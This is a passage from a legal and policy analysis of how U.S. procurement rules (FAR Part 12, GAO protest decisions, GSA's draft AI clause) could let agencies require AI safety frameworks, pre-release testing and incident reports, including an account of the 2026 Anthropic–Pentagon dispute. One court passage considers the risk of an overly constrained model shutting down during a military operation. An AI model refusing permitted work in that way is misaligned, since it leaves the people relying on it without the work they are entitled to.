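The bans are good evidence that the FAR Council will apply a law that doesn't mention commercial purchases to those purchases when it sees a security risk, but weaker evidence that it would do so for the sample clause. A contractor can usually comply with a ban by switching suppliers, and the government can often check compliance by finding out who made a part. An agency that wants a particular frontier model has only one developer to deal with, and judging whether that developer followed its safety framework takes expertise and access to internal records.

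The bans also mainly burden companies that sell or use a foreign rival's products. American suppliers may lose some cheap parts, but they also face fewer competitors. The sample clause would instead mainly burden the American developers the government most wants to buy from, giving the council a stronger argument for leaving the exemption in place.

Rules about a supplier's own conduct have not always applied to commercial purchases. The defense law on disclosing workers in China, for example, is a national security measure, but the codified DFARS exempts commercial contracts from it. Part B of Section 889 and the ethics rule do apply to commercial purchases. Compliance with Part B is a fairly simple question of fact, and Congress expressly told the council to apply the ethics rule.

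Based on these laws, incident reporting would be the easiest part of the sample clause to defend, because commercial contractors already report banned equipment and certain crimes. The ethics code and Section 5949's disclosures to private customers provide some support for a published framework. Testing before release has the least support. CMMC assessors may inspect a company before it wins a contract, but they look at how it protects government information. None of these laws gives the government access to a commercial product before the company has released it to anyone.

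## Can an agency add a clause that commercial buyers do not use?

If neither Congress nor the president requires the sample clause, an agency that wants it in a commercial contract must meet a test. Under the codified FAR, the agency must either show that private buyers customarily get similar terms or obtain a waiver. The deviation text that agencies now use sets a different test, stricter for individual contracting officers but possibly looser for agencies that write their own rules.

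### The limit in the codified text

The limit comes from the 1994 streamlining act and is now in 41 U.S.C. 3307. Congress told the FAR Council to list the clauses for commercial contracts. As far as practicable, the list may include only clauses that implement laws or executive orders and clauses consistent with standard commercial practice, and agencies may use only the clauses on the list. FAR 12.301(a), which SamSearch (2026) reproduces, sets the same limit for the contracts themselves, though its wording is "customary" rather than the statute's "standard".

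The words "to the maximum extent practicable" have allowed many more clauses into commercial contracts. An industry group, the Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), counted 28 FAR clauses listed for these contracts in 1995 and 99 in January 2025. The number required in every commercial contract rose from six to 26. The overhaul cut clauses later that year, which suggests that the FAR Council had not applied the limit very strictly to itself.

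FAR 12.302 controls what contracting officers can add to a particular contract. They start with clause 52.212-4, which contains standard terms for payment, termination and other matters, and may tailor most of it to suit the market. Under 12.302(c), they need a waiver for any change or added term that is inconsistent with customary commercial practice for the product or service they are buying.

For the sample clause, the process would go like this:

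1. **Market research.** The agency finds out what private customers get when they buy frontier models. It might ask banks and hospitals for their contracts with developers, and look for promises about safety frameworks, early testing and incident reports.
2. **Finding.** If such promises are common, the contracting officer documents this and adds the clause as an addendum. If they are not, the officer needs a waiver.
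3. **Waiver request.** The request must describe the customary practice, explain why the agency needs a different term, and include a determination that the customary practice doesn't meet the government's needs.
4. **Approval.** GSA's *512.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial products* lets the contracting officer's supervisor approve a waiver for one contract and the contracting director approve one for a class of contracts. At the Defense Department, the head of the contracting activity decides, according to the Department of Defense's *212.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial products*.
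5. **Solicitation.** The agency includes the term in the solicitation so that every bidder can take it into account.

GSA's *512.301 Solicitation provisions and contract clauses for the acquisition of commercial products* (2026) also calls for the agency's senior procurement executive to approve any clause that the FAR and GSAR don't prescribe for commercial purchases, or that isn't consistent with customary commercial practice. The sample clause would probably need this approval on both grounds.

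A supplier that objects to the clause can file a protest, normally before bids are due. It can argue that the agency did too little market research, that the research doesn't support the finding, that nobody approved a waiver, or that the justification for the waiver is unreasonable.

### What GAO has accepted as evidence

GAO has decided several protests under this rule, and Wifcon's *FAR 12.302* collects extracts from them. In *Smelkinson Sysco Food Services* (1999), a defense agency buying food wanted its suppliers to disclose information about profits on transfers within their own organizations. The agency argued that industry had not objected. GAO ruled that a lack of objections could not replace market research, especially since the agency had admitted that suppliers did not customarily disclose this information. Part (c) of the sample clause has the same weakness if private customers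 don't receive incident reports. An agency could not fix it by publishing a draft and noting that no developer objected.

*Verizon Wireless* (2012) concerned a GSA agreement for wireless services. GSA wanted the company to audit what agencies bought from it under other contracts and try to move those sales to the new agreement. As evidence that this was customary, GSA cited its program manager's experience and states, including Virginia and Missouri, that it said had mandatory statewide contracts. GAO sustained the protest because GSA had no example of the clause itself in commercial use.

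In *Red River Waste Solutions* (2016), the Army wanted to pay for trash collection by the ton. It had looked at other Army contracts, asked companies for comments and talked to one sales representative. Seven companies responded; four suggested monthly pricing and three had no comment. GAO found that this research did not support the Army's conclusion that per-ton pricing was customary. It also said that federal contracts are not generally part of the commercial marketplace, because otherwise almost anything the government buys could count as commercial. An agency therefore couldn't prove that the sample clause was customary by showing that ten other agencies already used it.

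Agencies have done better when they admitted that a term was unusual and obtained a waiver. In *PWC Logistics* (2009), the Defense Department added terms on rebates, discounts and price records to its military food contracts. Federal prosecutors were investigating whether the existing supplier had overcharged the government by hundreds of millions of dollars on food for Iraq, Kuwait and Jordan. The contracting officer's supervisor signed the waiver, and GAO upheld it. In *U.S. Foodservice* (2011), GAO upheld a similar waiver that cited fraud indictments and an inspector general's report. That waiver also let the government change delivery requirements without the supplier's agreement, a power the agency said it needed to feed troops every day.

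An agency that wanted the sample clause should therefore seek a waiver rather than argue that the clause is customary. In both food cases, the government was trying to avoid being overcharged under its own contracts. An agency could give a fairly similar reason for requiring incident reports, which is that it needs them to protect its own systems. Part (b) would be harder to justify because it gives government testers access to every new frontier model, including ones the agency has no plans to buy. GAO reviews waivers only for reasonableness, so a well-documented national security reason might be enough, but neither food decision shows that an agency can use a waiver to protect the public.

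The agency would also have to treat bidders equally. In *Diebold* (2011), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency relaxed liability terms at one company's request without telling the other bidders, and GAO sustained a protest. If one developer persuaded the agency to drop part (b), the agency would have to offer the same change to the other bidders.

### *CGI Federal* and orders from the Schedule

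The most important court decision for frontier models concerned Medicare. CMS, the agency that runs the program, pays contractors a share of the overpayments they identify. Under their 2008 contracts, the contractors could bill CMS when it collected the money from the healthcare provider, typically 41 days after demanding it. In 2014, CMS requested quotes for new orders under a GSA Schedule contract. Under the new orders, the contractors could not bill until the provider's challenge had passed the second of five levels of appeal, typically 120 to 420 days after the demand.

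CGI Federal protested these terms instead of bidding. It lost at GAO, which reasoned that Part 12 was not mandatory for Schedule purchases, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reverses CFC's CGI Federal Decision*. The Court of Federal Claims also ruled for the government.

The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *CGI Federal Inc. v. United States*. Judge Moore (2015) wrote that a request for quotes is a solicitation and an order is a contract, so the rule against terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice applied to both. If the FAR's rules on Schedule orders conflicted with Part 12, Part 12 took precedence. An agency ordering ChatGPT from the Schedule therefore cannot avoid the rule by adding the sample clause to its order rather than to GSA's underlying contract.

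The government did not dispute that the payment terms were inconsistent with customary practice, so the court never had to decide how an agency proves what is customary. GAO's decisions are more useful on that point.

The ruling also made it easier to challenge a clause. CGI had never submitted a bid, but the court let it sue because it had protested to GAO before bidding closed and had gone to court within three business days of losing there. The court allowed this even though the terms disadvantaged every potential bidder equally. A developer that sells directly to agencies could therefore challenge the sample clause without bidding, even if the clause applied to all its rivals. A developer that sells only through a reseller would probably have to rely on the reseller to protest, since *Percipient* limits these cases to actual and prospective bidders.

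### What the overhaul changed

In the deviation text, section 12.301 now covers notifications and 12.302 covers subcontracts. The rules on clauses are in 12.205, as the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) shows. GSA's supplement, effective June 13, 2026, still refers to tailoring under FAR 12.302, so a contracting officer who looks up that reference in the deviation text will find the section on subcontracts.

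| | Codified text (12.301 and 12.302) | Deviation text (12.205) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the standard terms in 52.212-4 | Allowed after market research if the change fits customary practice | Allowed to reflect customary practice |
| Adding a clause that Part 12 does not prescribe | Allowed if it fits customary practice, or with a waiver | Generally needs a deviation, unless an agency supplement directs its use |
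| What a waiver does | Lets an agency add an unusual term | Lets an agency drop or change a prescribed clause |
| Who approves a waiver | Depends on the agency's procedures | Head of the contracting activity for one purchase; senior procurement executive for a class |

Contracting officers now have less freedom to add clauses. The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation lets them include other FAR clauses at their discretion, within the limits of 12.302. The deviation text allows discretionary clauses only for certain subjects, such as contract options and government property. Any other clause needs a deviation, apparently even if private buyers routinely use it. An officer could try to write a customary safety promise into 52.212-4 as a tailored term, but a separate AI safety clause would not qualify.

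The waiver procedure now allows clauses to be removed rather than added. A contracting officer who finds a clause inconsistent with customary commercial practice can ask to remove it, unless it implements a statute or executive order. So even if the FAR Council added the sample clause to the table of required clauses as a matter of policy, a developer could press for its removal one contract at a time. The head of the contracting activity would have to approve the removal, but might do so if the agency badly wanted the model.

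Agencies that write their own supplements may have more freedom than before. The codified text lets a supplement add clauses only for laws specific to that agency or with a senior official's approval. Part 12 no longer repeats that condition, and under 12.205(d), a contracting officer needs no deviation for a clause that a supplement directs them to use. GSA could therefore try to add a safety clause to the GSAR, and the Defense Department could try to add one to the DFARS, subject to the department's separate list of clauses for commercial contracts.

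Both agencies would still have to follow 41 U.S.C. 3307, which the overhaul did not change. A protester could argue that a clause in a supplement goes beyond what the statute allows. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) raised the similar question of what authority GSA had to require departures from commercial practice in its draft AI clause.

The reasoning in *CGI Federal* should still apply, because the deviation text covers both solicitations and contracts and gives Part 12 precedence over conflicting parts of the FAR. How GAO will review deviations is less certain, because its decisions on waivers relied on the findings that 12.302(c) required, and the new Part 12 does not require the same ones. No published decision appears to have tested the new wording, and a final rule could still change it.

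The deviation text also discourages government testing. Under it, agencies should let suppliers of commercial products use their own quality assurance systems where practicable, and should rely on suppliers of commercial services to do the testing needed to show that the services meet the contract. Part (b) of the sample clause would do nearly the opposite, although its testing is for dangerous capabilities rather than for whether the product works as promised.

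A clause is still possible without a statute or executive order behind it. The Energy Department's table of required clauses lists the source of six clauses as "Other". One covers identity checks for contractors' staff, and another covers contractor personnel working in certain operational areas overseas. Several of the six have an obvious connection to the work under the contract, which parts (a) and (b) of the sample clause largely lack.

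### Executive Order 14271

President Trump's Executive Order 14271, issued in April 2025, makes it harder for agencies to avoid Part 12 by asking for a noncommercial product. A contracting officer who wants one must get approval from a senior official, normally the agency's senior procurement executive, by submitting market research and an explanation of why no commercial product meets the need. The order also gave agencies 60 days to review their open solicitations for noncommercial products.

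The order does not define customary commercial practice or specify which clauses belong in a commercial contract. But an official who wanted a custom model mainly to impose the sample clause would now have to justify that choice within the agency before the purchase, as well as defend it against a protest like Palantir's.

### Would an executive order remove the obstacle?

Yes, an agency can add such a clause under the customary-practice rule. Both section 3307 and the codified FAR allow clauses that implement executive orders, whether or not private buyers use them. The deviation text follows the same approach. The Energy Department's table includes clauses based on executive orders about convict labor, paid sick leave and texting while driving.

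A 2026 order on diversity programs shows how quickly the government can add such a clause. President Trump issued Executive Order 14398 on March 26, and Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, told the agency's contracting staff to start using the resulting clause on April 27 (Koses, 2026, *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*). The clause forbids what the order calls "racially discriminatory DEI activities". It covers commercial purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, and contractors must include it in commercial subcontracts at every tier. It does not apply where the work or delivery is outside the United States. The government can inspect a contractor's books and records to check compliance.

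GSA also wanted the clause in existing contracts, including its Schedule contracts, by July 24. If a contractor refused, the contracting officer was to consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs or should end. A president could use the same method to get the sample clause into Schedule contracts within about four months, without waiting for agencies to add it to their orders. The flowdown would also help the clause reach developers that sell through resellers or integrators.

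Such an order would have to require the clause and make clear that the clause covers commercial purchases. An instruction to "promote safe AI" would not be enough, because an agency could follow it without adding any particular term. The order on ideological neutrality in AI is another example of a president using procurement to influence how models behave.

The president would also need legal authority, and presidents usually rely on 40 U.S.C. 121, which lets them set policies for economical and efficient federal procurement. Several courts that blocked the COVID-19 order for contractors found that it probably went beyond this authority. The diversity clause is limited to conduct "in connection with the performance of work under this contract", while parts (a) and (b) of the sample clause cover models that the government may never buy. A court could accept that unsafe suppliers are unreliable,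 but the connection to procurement is weaker than it would be for incidents affecting an agency's own systems.

Paperwork rules could also delay enforcement. The diversity clause requires contractors to provide reports, and the FAR Council had to ask OMB to approve this collection of information. Koses told GSA's staff that, until OMB approved it, they should enforce the records requirement only for existing records in individual investigations. Parts (a) and (c) of the sample clause also require companies to supply information, so agencies might not be able to fully enforce the clause until some time after they add it to contracts.

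### Are safety frameworks and incident reports already customary?

Supporters of the sample clause could argue that it requires little that developers don't already do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under these state laws, the companies that agencies want to buy from will have to do most of what parts (a) and (c) require, even without a federal contract.

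The argument doesn't support part (b), since neither law gives government testers a right to test a model before release. Developers let some business customers use new models early, but those customers are usually trying out a product at the developer's invitation and have no contractual right to check it for dangerous capabilities.

Developers would reply that customary commercial practice means the terms between buyers and sellers. SB 53 creates duties that a developer owes to the public and the state of California, regardless of how many customers it has. If a developer ignores its own safety framework, that alone doesn't give a bank that subscribes to its model a right to cancel the contract and recover damages. The FAR's rules on market research support this reading, since they direct agencies to look at the practices under which companies make commercial sales, such as warranties and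 discounts.

An agency could argue that 12.302(c) restricts only terms that are *inconsistent* with customary practice, and that a promise to obey an existing law might be absent from most private contracts without being inconsistent with them. But in *Verizon Wireless*, GAO expected GSA to show that the clause was customary, and in *Smelkinson Sysco* it was enough that private buyers did not ask for the disclosure. The sample clause would also add to the developer's risks, because the government could enforce it as a customer, in addition to any action by the state.

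The developers' reply is therefore probably right for now, though no published decision seems to address the question. State laws could still lead to new contract terms. For example, European data protection law requires many businesses to have written contracts with companies that process personal data for them, and those contracts must cover security and help with data breaches. Such terms are now routine in software contracts. SB 53 does not require customers to add any contract terms, but banks or insurers might start asking developers to promise to follow their own frameworks. An agency could then use those contracts as evidence that commercial buyers use such clauses.

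Agencies might already get a limited version of part (a) from the standard terms. The codified clause 52.212-4 requires the contractor to comply with federal, state and local laws "applicable to its performance under this contract." If a developer sold a model directly to an agency while breaking SB 53, the agency could argue that the developer had also broken the contract. The developer would answer that publishing a framework is a general duty, not part of performing this contract, and a reseller could say that SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

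### Using safety to choose a supplier

An agency that can't require the sample clause could still consider safety when it compares bids. Under the deviation text, it evaluates commercial products partly on how well they meet its requirements, and it has broad discretion in comparing quotes. It could give credit to a developer for a clear safety framework or a good record of handling incidents, if these were relevant to its needs. The limit on added clauses would not apply in the same way, because no bidder would have to accept a new duty.

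This would have less effect after the award. A developer could win the contract because of its framework and weaken it a month later, unless the agency had made the relevant part of the bid binding. This would also have little effect if the agency had already decided which model it wanted.

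## Do the vendor's terms or the government's terms govern?

When an agency buys a frontier model commercially, the contract usually combines FAR clauses with the vendor's terms, which include a licence or terms of service and a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. If the sample clause conflicted with the vendor's terms, its force would depend on which prevailed.

### The starting rule for software

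The rule for software favors the vendor. Under the codified text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software* (2026), agencies must accept the licence that vendors customarily give the public if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The deviation text keeps this rule almost word for word as section 12.107. The Defense Department's codified version, DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy*, has similar exceptions for procurement law and users' needs.

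The exception for the government's needs gives agencies some room to negotiate. But both regulations restrict what an agency can ask a software vendor to disclose. Under the FAR, an agency generally may not require technical information that the public does not customarily get. This could be a problem for part (c) of the sample clause, because a useful incident report might have to explain how a model got around its safeguards. The DFARS rule omits the word "generally", but lets the department require documentation of changes made at government expense. If the department paid to retrain a model for classified work, it could ask how the developer retrained it, but not how the developer built the original.

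These rules cover software licences, so they may not strictly apply when an agency buys access to a hosted model as a service. But the standard commercial clause, 52.212-4, covers terms of service as well as licences.

### Which terms prevail in a conflict

Clause 52.212-4 ranks the parts of a commercial contract. The table shows how the ranking in the deviation text, as published by the Department of Energy, applies to a conflict between the sample clause and a vendor's licence. The licence is assumed to be in an addendum, where it would normally be under the FAR's software rule.

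| Where the sample clause appears | Rank | Which term prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule of supplies and services | 1 | Sample clause |
| Standard clause incorporated in the contract | 3 | Sample clause |
| Addendum | 4 | Unclear, because both have the same rank |
| Ordinary paragraph of 52.212-4 | 6 | Licence |
| Attachment or exhibit | 7 | Licence |
| Specification | 8 | Licence |

A contracting officer who wrote a safety promise into an ordinary paragraph of 52.212-4 could therefore produce a term that ranks below the vendor's licence. The sample clause would be safer as a standard clause. Third place in the order of precedence belongs only to the old checklist, 52.212-5, under the codified text, but to all other incorporated clauses under the deviation text.

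The ranking can also help the vendor change its terms later. Paragraph (d) of the deviation clause allows changes to the contract only by written agreement, but that paragraph ranks sixth, so a licence in an addendum that let the vendor update its usage policy at any time would apparently prevail. The Environmental Protection Agency, explaining why it wanted its own rule on vendor agreements, warned that the FAR's ranking was unclear and might let those agreements supersede federal contract terms. GSA uses its own version of 52.212-4, which overrides more of the vendor's terms.

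The FAR clause itself voids only vendor terms that would make the government cover the vendor's losses in violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided. Such a term is unenforceable even if an employee clicks "I agree". The clause does not affect restrictions on how the agency uses a model.

But a vendor may have trouble enforcing those restrictions. Under 52.212-4, the contractor must "proceed diligently with performance" until a dispute is resolved. This duty ranks second in the clause's order of precedence, above any licence term that lets the vendor suspend service. A developer that cut off an agency for breaking the developer's usage policy could therefore be in breach of contract.

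### What vendor terms promise about safety

Usage policies mostly restrict the customer. A vendor may also promise to protect the customer's data, but its terms seldom cover how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities or secure their weights. The sample clause would instead put duties on the developer and leave the agency free to use the model as it likes. An agency could accept both the policy and the clause without conflict.

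Anthropic's terms for military users are an example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and has customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker monitoring system that scores the risk of each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

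The defense usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026, it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called the policy a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

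The government already does some of the testing that part (b) would require. Cloud providers and the Defense Department test each new Claude model before the department approves it for operational use. But this testing concerns the department's own use and doesn't have to happen before the model's public release. Anthropic also briefed officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The court's order doesn't mention any contract that required the briefings or the access.

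### How the Anthropic dispute began

In fall 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

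Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the restrictions.

The department held that a vendor should not decide which lawful military operations its product could support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026) later defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that when the military depends on a vendor's model, the vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A commander might not know in advance whether the vendor would consider an operation within its policy.

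On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. This was agency policy, not a statute or executive order. If the department tried to add the term to a FAR Part 12 contract, a vendor could argue that it was inconsistent with customary commercial practice, since AI services normally come with usage policies. The department could answer that the vendor's usual licence did not meet its needs.

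Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

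The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the 2018 supply-chain act behind the Acronis exclusion. In the main justification, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, and cited an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Before the designations, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

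### Two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive review of designations under section 4713. The district court in California heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. It temporarily blocked them in March and, on August 27, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

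Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The designation also went beyond section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the department kept negotiating after signing the designation. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin noted that the department remained free to choose another AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

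The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, read section 4713 to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no kill switch, but it shaped Claude's behavior each time it trained a new version, and the department would need new versions. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

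The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the statute means deliberate subversion and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its usage restrictions. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being labeled a security threat.

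The two rulings are compatible because the statutes define the risk differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

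Neither court had to decide whether a vendor's usage policy takes precedence over a government clause. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it survives, gives the Defense Department a much stronger way to remove a vendor's restrictions than the FAR's order of precedence does. The ruling would be less useful for imposing the sample clause, because a developer that refuses to publish a safety framework is not obviously creating a risk that someone will manipulate its product. The department might have a better argument against a developer that refused all testing, since officials could then say they had no way to rule out hidden changes.

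### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The company accepted the "all lawful purposes" language but said the agreement still protected three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The table compares the wording OpenAI published, including its March 2 additions, with the Anthropic terms described in the California ruling.

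| Subject | Anthropic's defense usage policy | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Technical enforcement | None | OpenAI runs and updates safeguards in the cloud |
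| Developer's duty to test models or report incidents | None described | None in the published wording |

OpenAI argued that these protections were stronger than Anthropic's because they did not depend mainly on a usage policy. It said it would keep control of its safeguards, supply the models only through the cloud, and involve security-cleared staff. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

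Critics focused on the exceptions. The Decoder wrote that "all lawful use" left a lot of room for interpretation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) noted that Altman's commitment on weapons closely followed existing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's prohibition. Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

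OpenAI replied that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not allow. Bloomberg Government noted that cloud networks could also run automated decision-making systems, though they are easier to control or cut off. OpenAI also said that later changes to law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but the main limit applies wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, without specifying which version of those rules applies.

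The department had objected that Anthropic might interfere with a model during operations, yet OpenAI seems to have more technical ability to do so. OpenAI can update its safeguards while the department is using the model, whereas Anthropic could not change Claude once it was deployed. The department may have cared more about who had the contractual right to decide, or may have trusted OpenAI more. For the sample clause, it matters more that even OpenAI's technical protections are mostly powers it keeps rather than duties it owes the government. The published wording does not require OpenAI to follow a safety framework or report an incident.

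### Which legal instruments were involved

Anthropic's direct award from July 2025 was a prototype OT, but the department mainly used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and Michael's memo refers to terms in an "existing contract with our Prime contractor". At least some of the disputed restrictions therefore reached the department through another company.

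OpenAI's announcement does not identify the contract instrument either, but the agreement was probably an amendment to the company's 2025 OT. If so, neither the FAR's software rule nor clause 52.212-4 applied by default, and the parties could set their own order of precedence. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. Under an OT, its ability to do so would depend on what the parties agreed about disputes, because the FAR's duty to keep performing would apply only if they included it.

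## What happened when GSA wrote an AI clause for commercial contracts?

GSA spent much of 2026 writing an AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for the contracts it manages for other agencies. It published two drafts and gave up several of the terms that vendors disliked most before adopting the clause that fall. No statute prescribed the clause's terms, so its history is a fairly good test of whether an agency can add AI terms to commercial contracts on its own initiative.

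### The March draft

GSA released the first draft on March 6 with its advance notice for Refresh 31 of the Multiple Award Schedule. A refresh updates the Schedule's standard terms, and GSA then offers the same changes to existing contract holders through a "mass modification". According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), companies had two weeks to comment and would have had 60 days to accept the modification once GSA issued it.

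GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered much more than safeguarding. It gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A usage policy against mass surveillance would therefore have had no force if the surveillance was lawful. The draft added that vendors did not have to retrain a model or change its weights, but left unclear what they should do about refusals they had already trained into the model.

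Anthropic had rejected very similar wording from the Defense Department a week earlier, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) presents GSA's draft as following their split. But GSA's text is dated February, and Alston & Bird dates the first version to January, so GSA may have written the licence before the split.

The draft avoided the ranking problem under clause 52.212-4 by treating the AI clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first. Under the draft, the AI clause also overrode any conflicting terms from the contractor or an outside AI supplier. The sample clause could use the same approach.

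The contractor was responsible for that outside company's compliance. A reseller such as Carahsoft would have been responsible for how OpenAI handled government data, but could have controlled OpenAI only through their private agreement.

The draft also banned foreign AI, including any components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. An American company could not have used a product built on an open model from France's Mistral or China's Alibaba.

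An agency and its supplier could agree to change the license, the data rules and the notices about model updates for a particular order, but not the foreign AI ban, the incident reports or the government's right to evaluate the system. An agency could therefore have accepted a vendor's usage policy, though it would have started from a contract that favored the government.

In a notice to Schedule contractors, GSA (2026) soon extended the comment period to April 3 and said it would consider the comments but not formally respond to them. It also dropped the clause from Refresh 31 and expected to add it in Refresh 32, according to Winvale, a consultancy for government contractors. GSA later planned to include it in Refresh 34 instead.

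### The June revision

GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register on June 17. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), set an August 3 deadline for comments and left open whether GSA would proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both. GSA also planned a listening session for July 14, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

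GSA retitled the clause "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems (LLMs)" and narrowed its scope to match. PubK Group explains that the revised clause applied when a large language model (LLM) processed government data, with exceptions for embedded commercial products and incidental LLM features. It might therefore not have covered a spreadsheet program with an optional writing assistant, but it would have covered a chatbot subscription.

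Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the removal of the sweeping licence among several new protections for contractors. GSA also limited contractors' liability for the cost of shutting a system down, protected trade secrets from the documentation duties, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before it terminated a contract for cause.

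GSA replaced the foreign AI ban with a requirement to manage the risks of foreign control. The June draft expressly allowed open-source components if the contractor met security conditions, according to Open Source For You's *GSA Embraces Open Source AI With New Federal Rules*.

But the June draft spread its duties more widely among suppliers. It defined four roles (LLM developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider) and required contractors to pass the relevant duties to subcontractors in those roles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties would reach companies throughout the supply chain, even those with no contract with the government. The sample clause would need to cover a similar range of companies.

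The new title also made the draft sound narrower than it was. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) points out that the draft still covered intellectual property and ethical AI development as well as data protection.

### Who objected

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir made the broadest objection, asking GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. It argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the duties were "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices in the commercial market". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes these comments along with objections from Nvidia, Microsoft and trade groups.

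The argument about authority has some force because agencies across the government order from GSA's contracts, and a GSA clause can affect those purchases. GSA could answer that it was only setting terms for its own contracts. An agency that disliked those terms could hold its own competition or use another agency's contract.

The objection about commercial practice is harder to assess as a whole because the clause combines very different terms. AI developers commonly promise not to train on their business customers' data, so a ban on training with government data is close to what private buyers get. But private buyers rarely get a right to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" or a say in which country its components come from. A supplier would therefore do better to challenge particular terms than to call the whole clause uncommercial.

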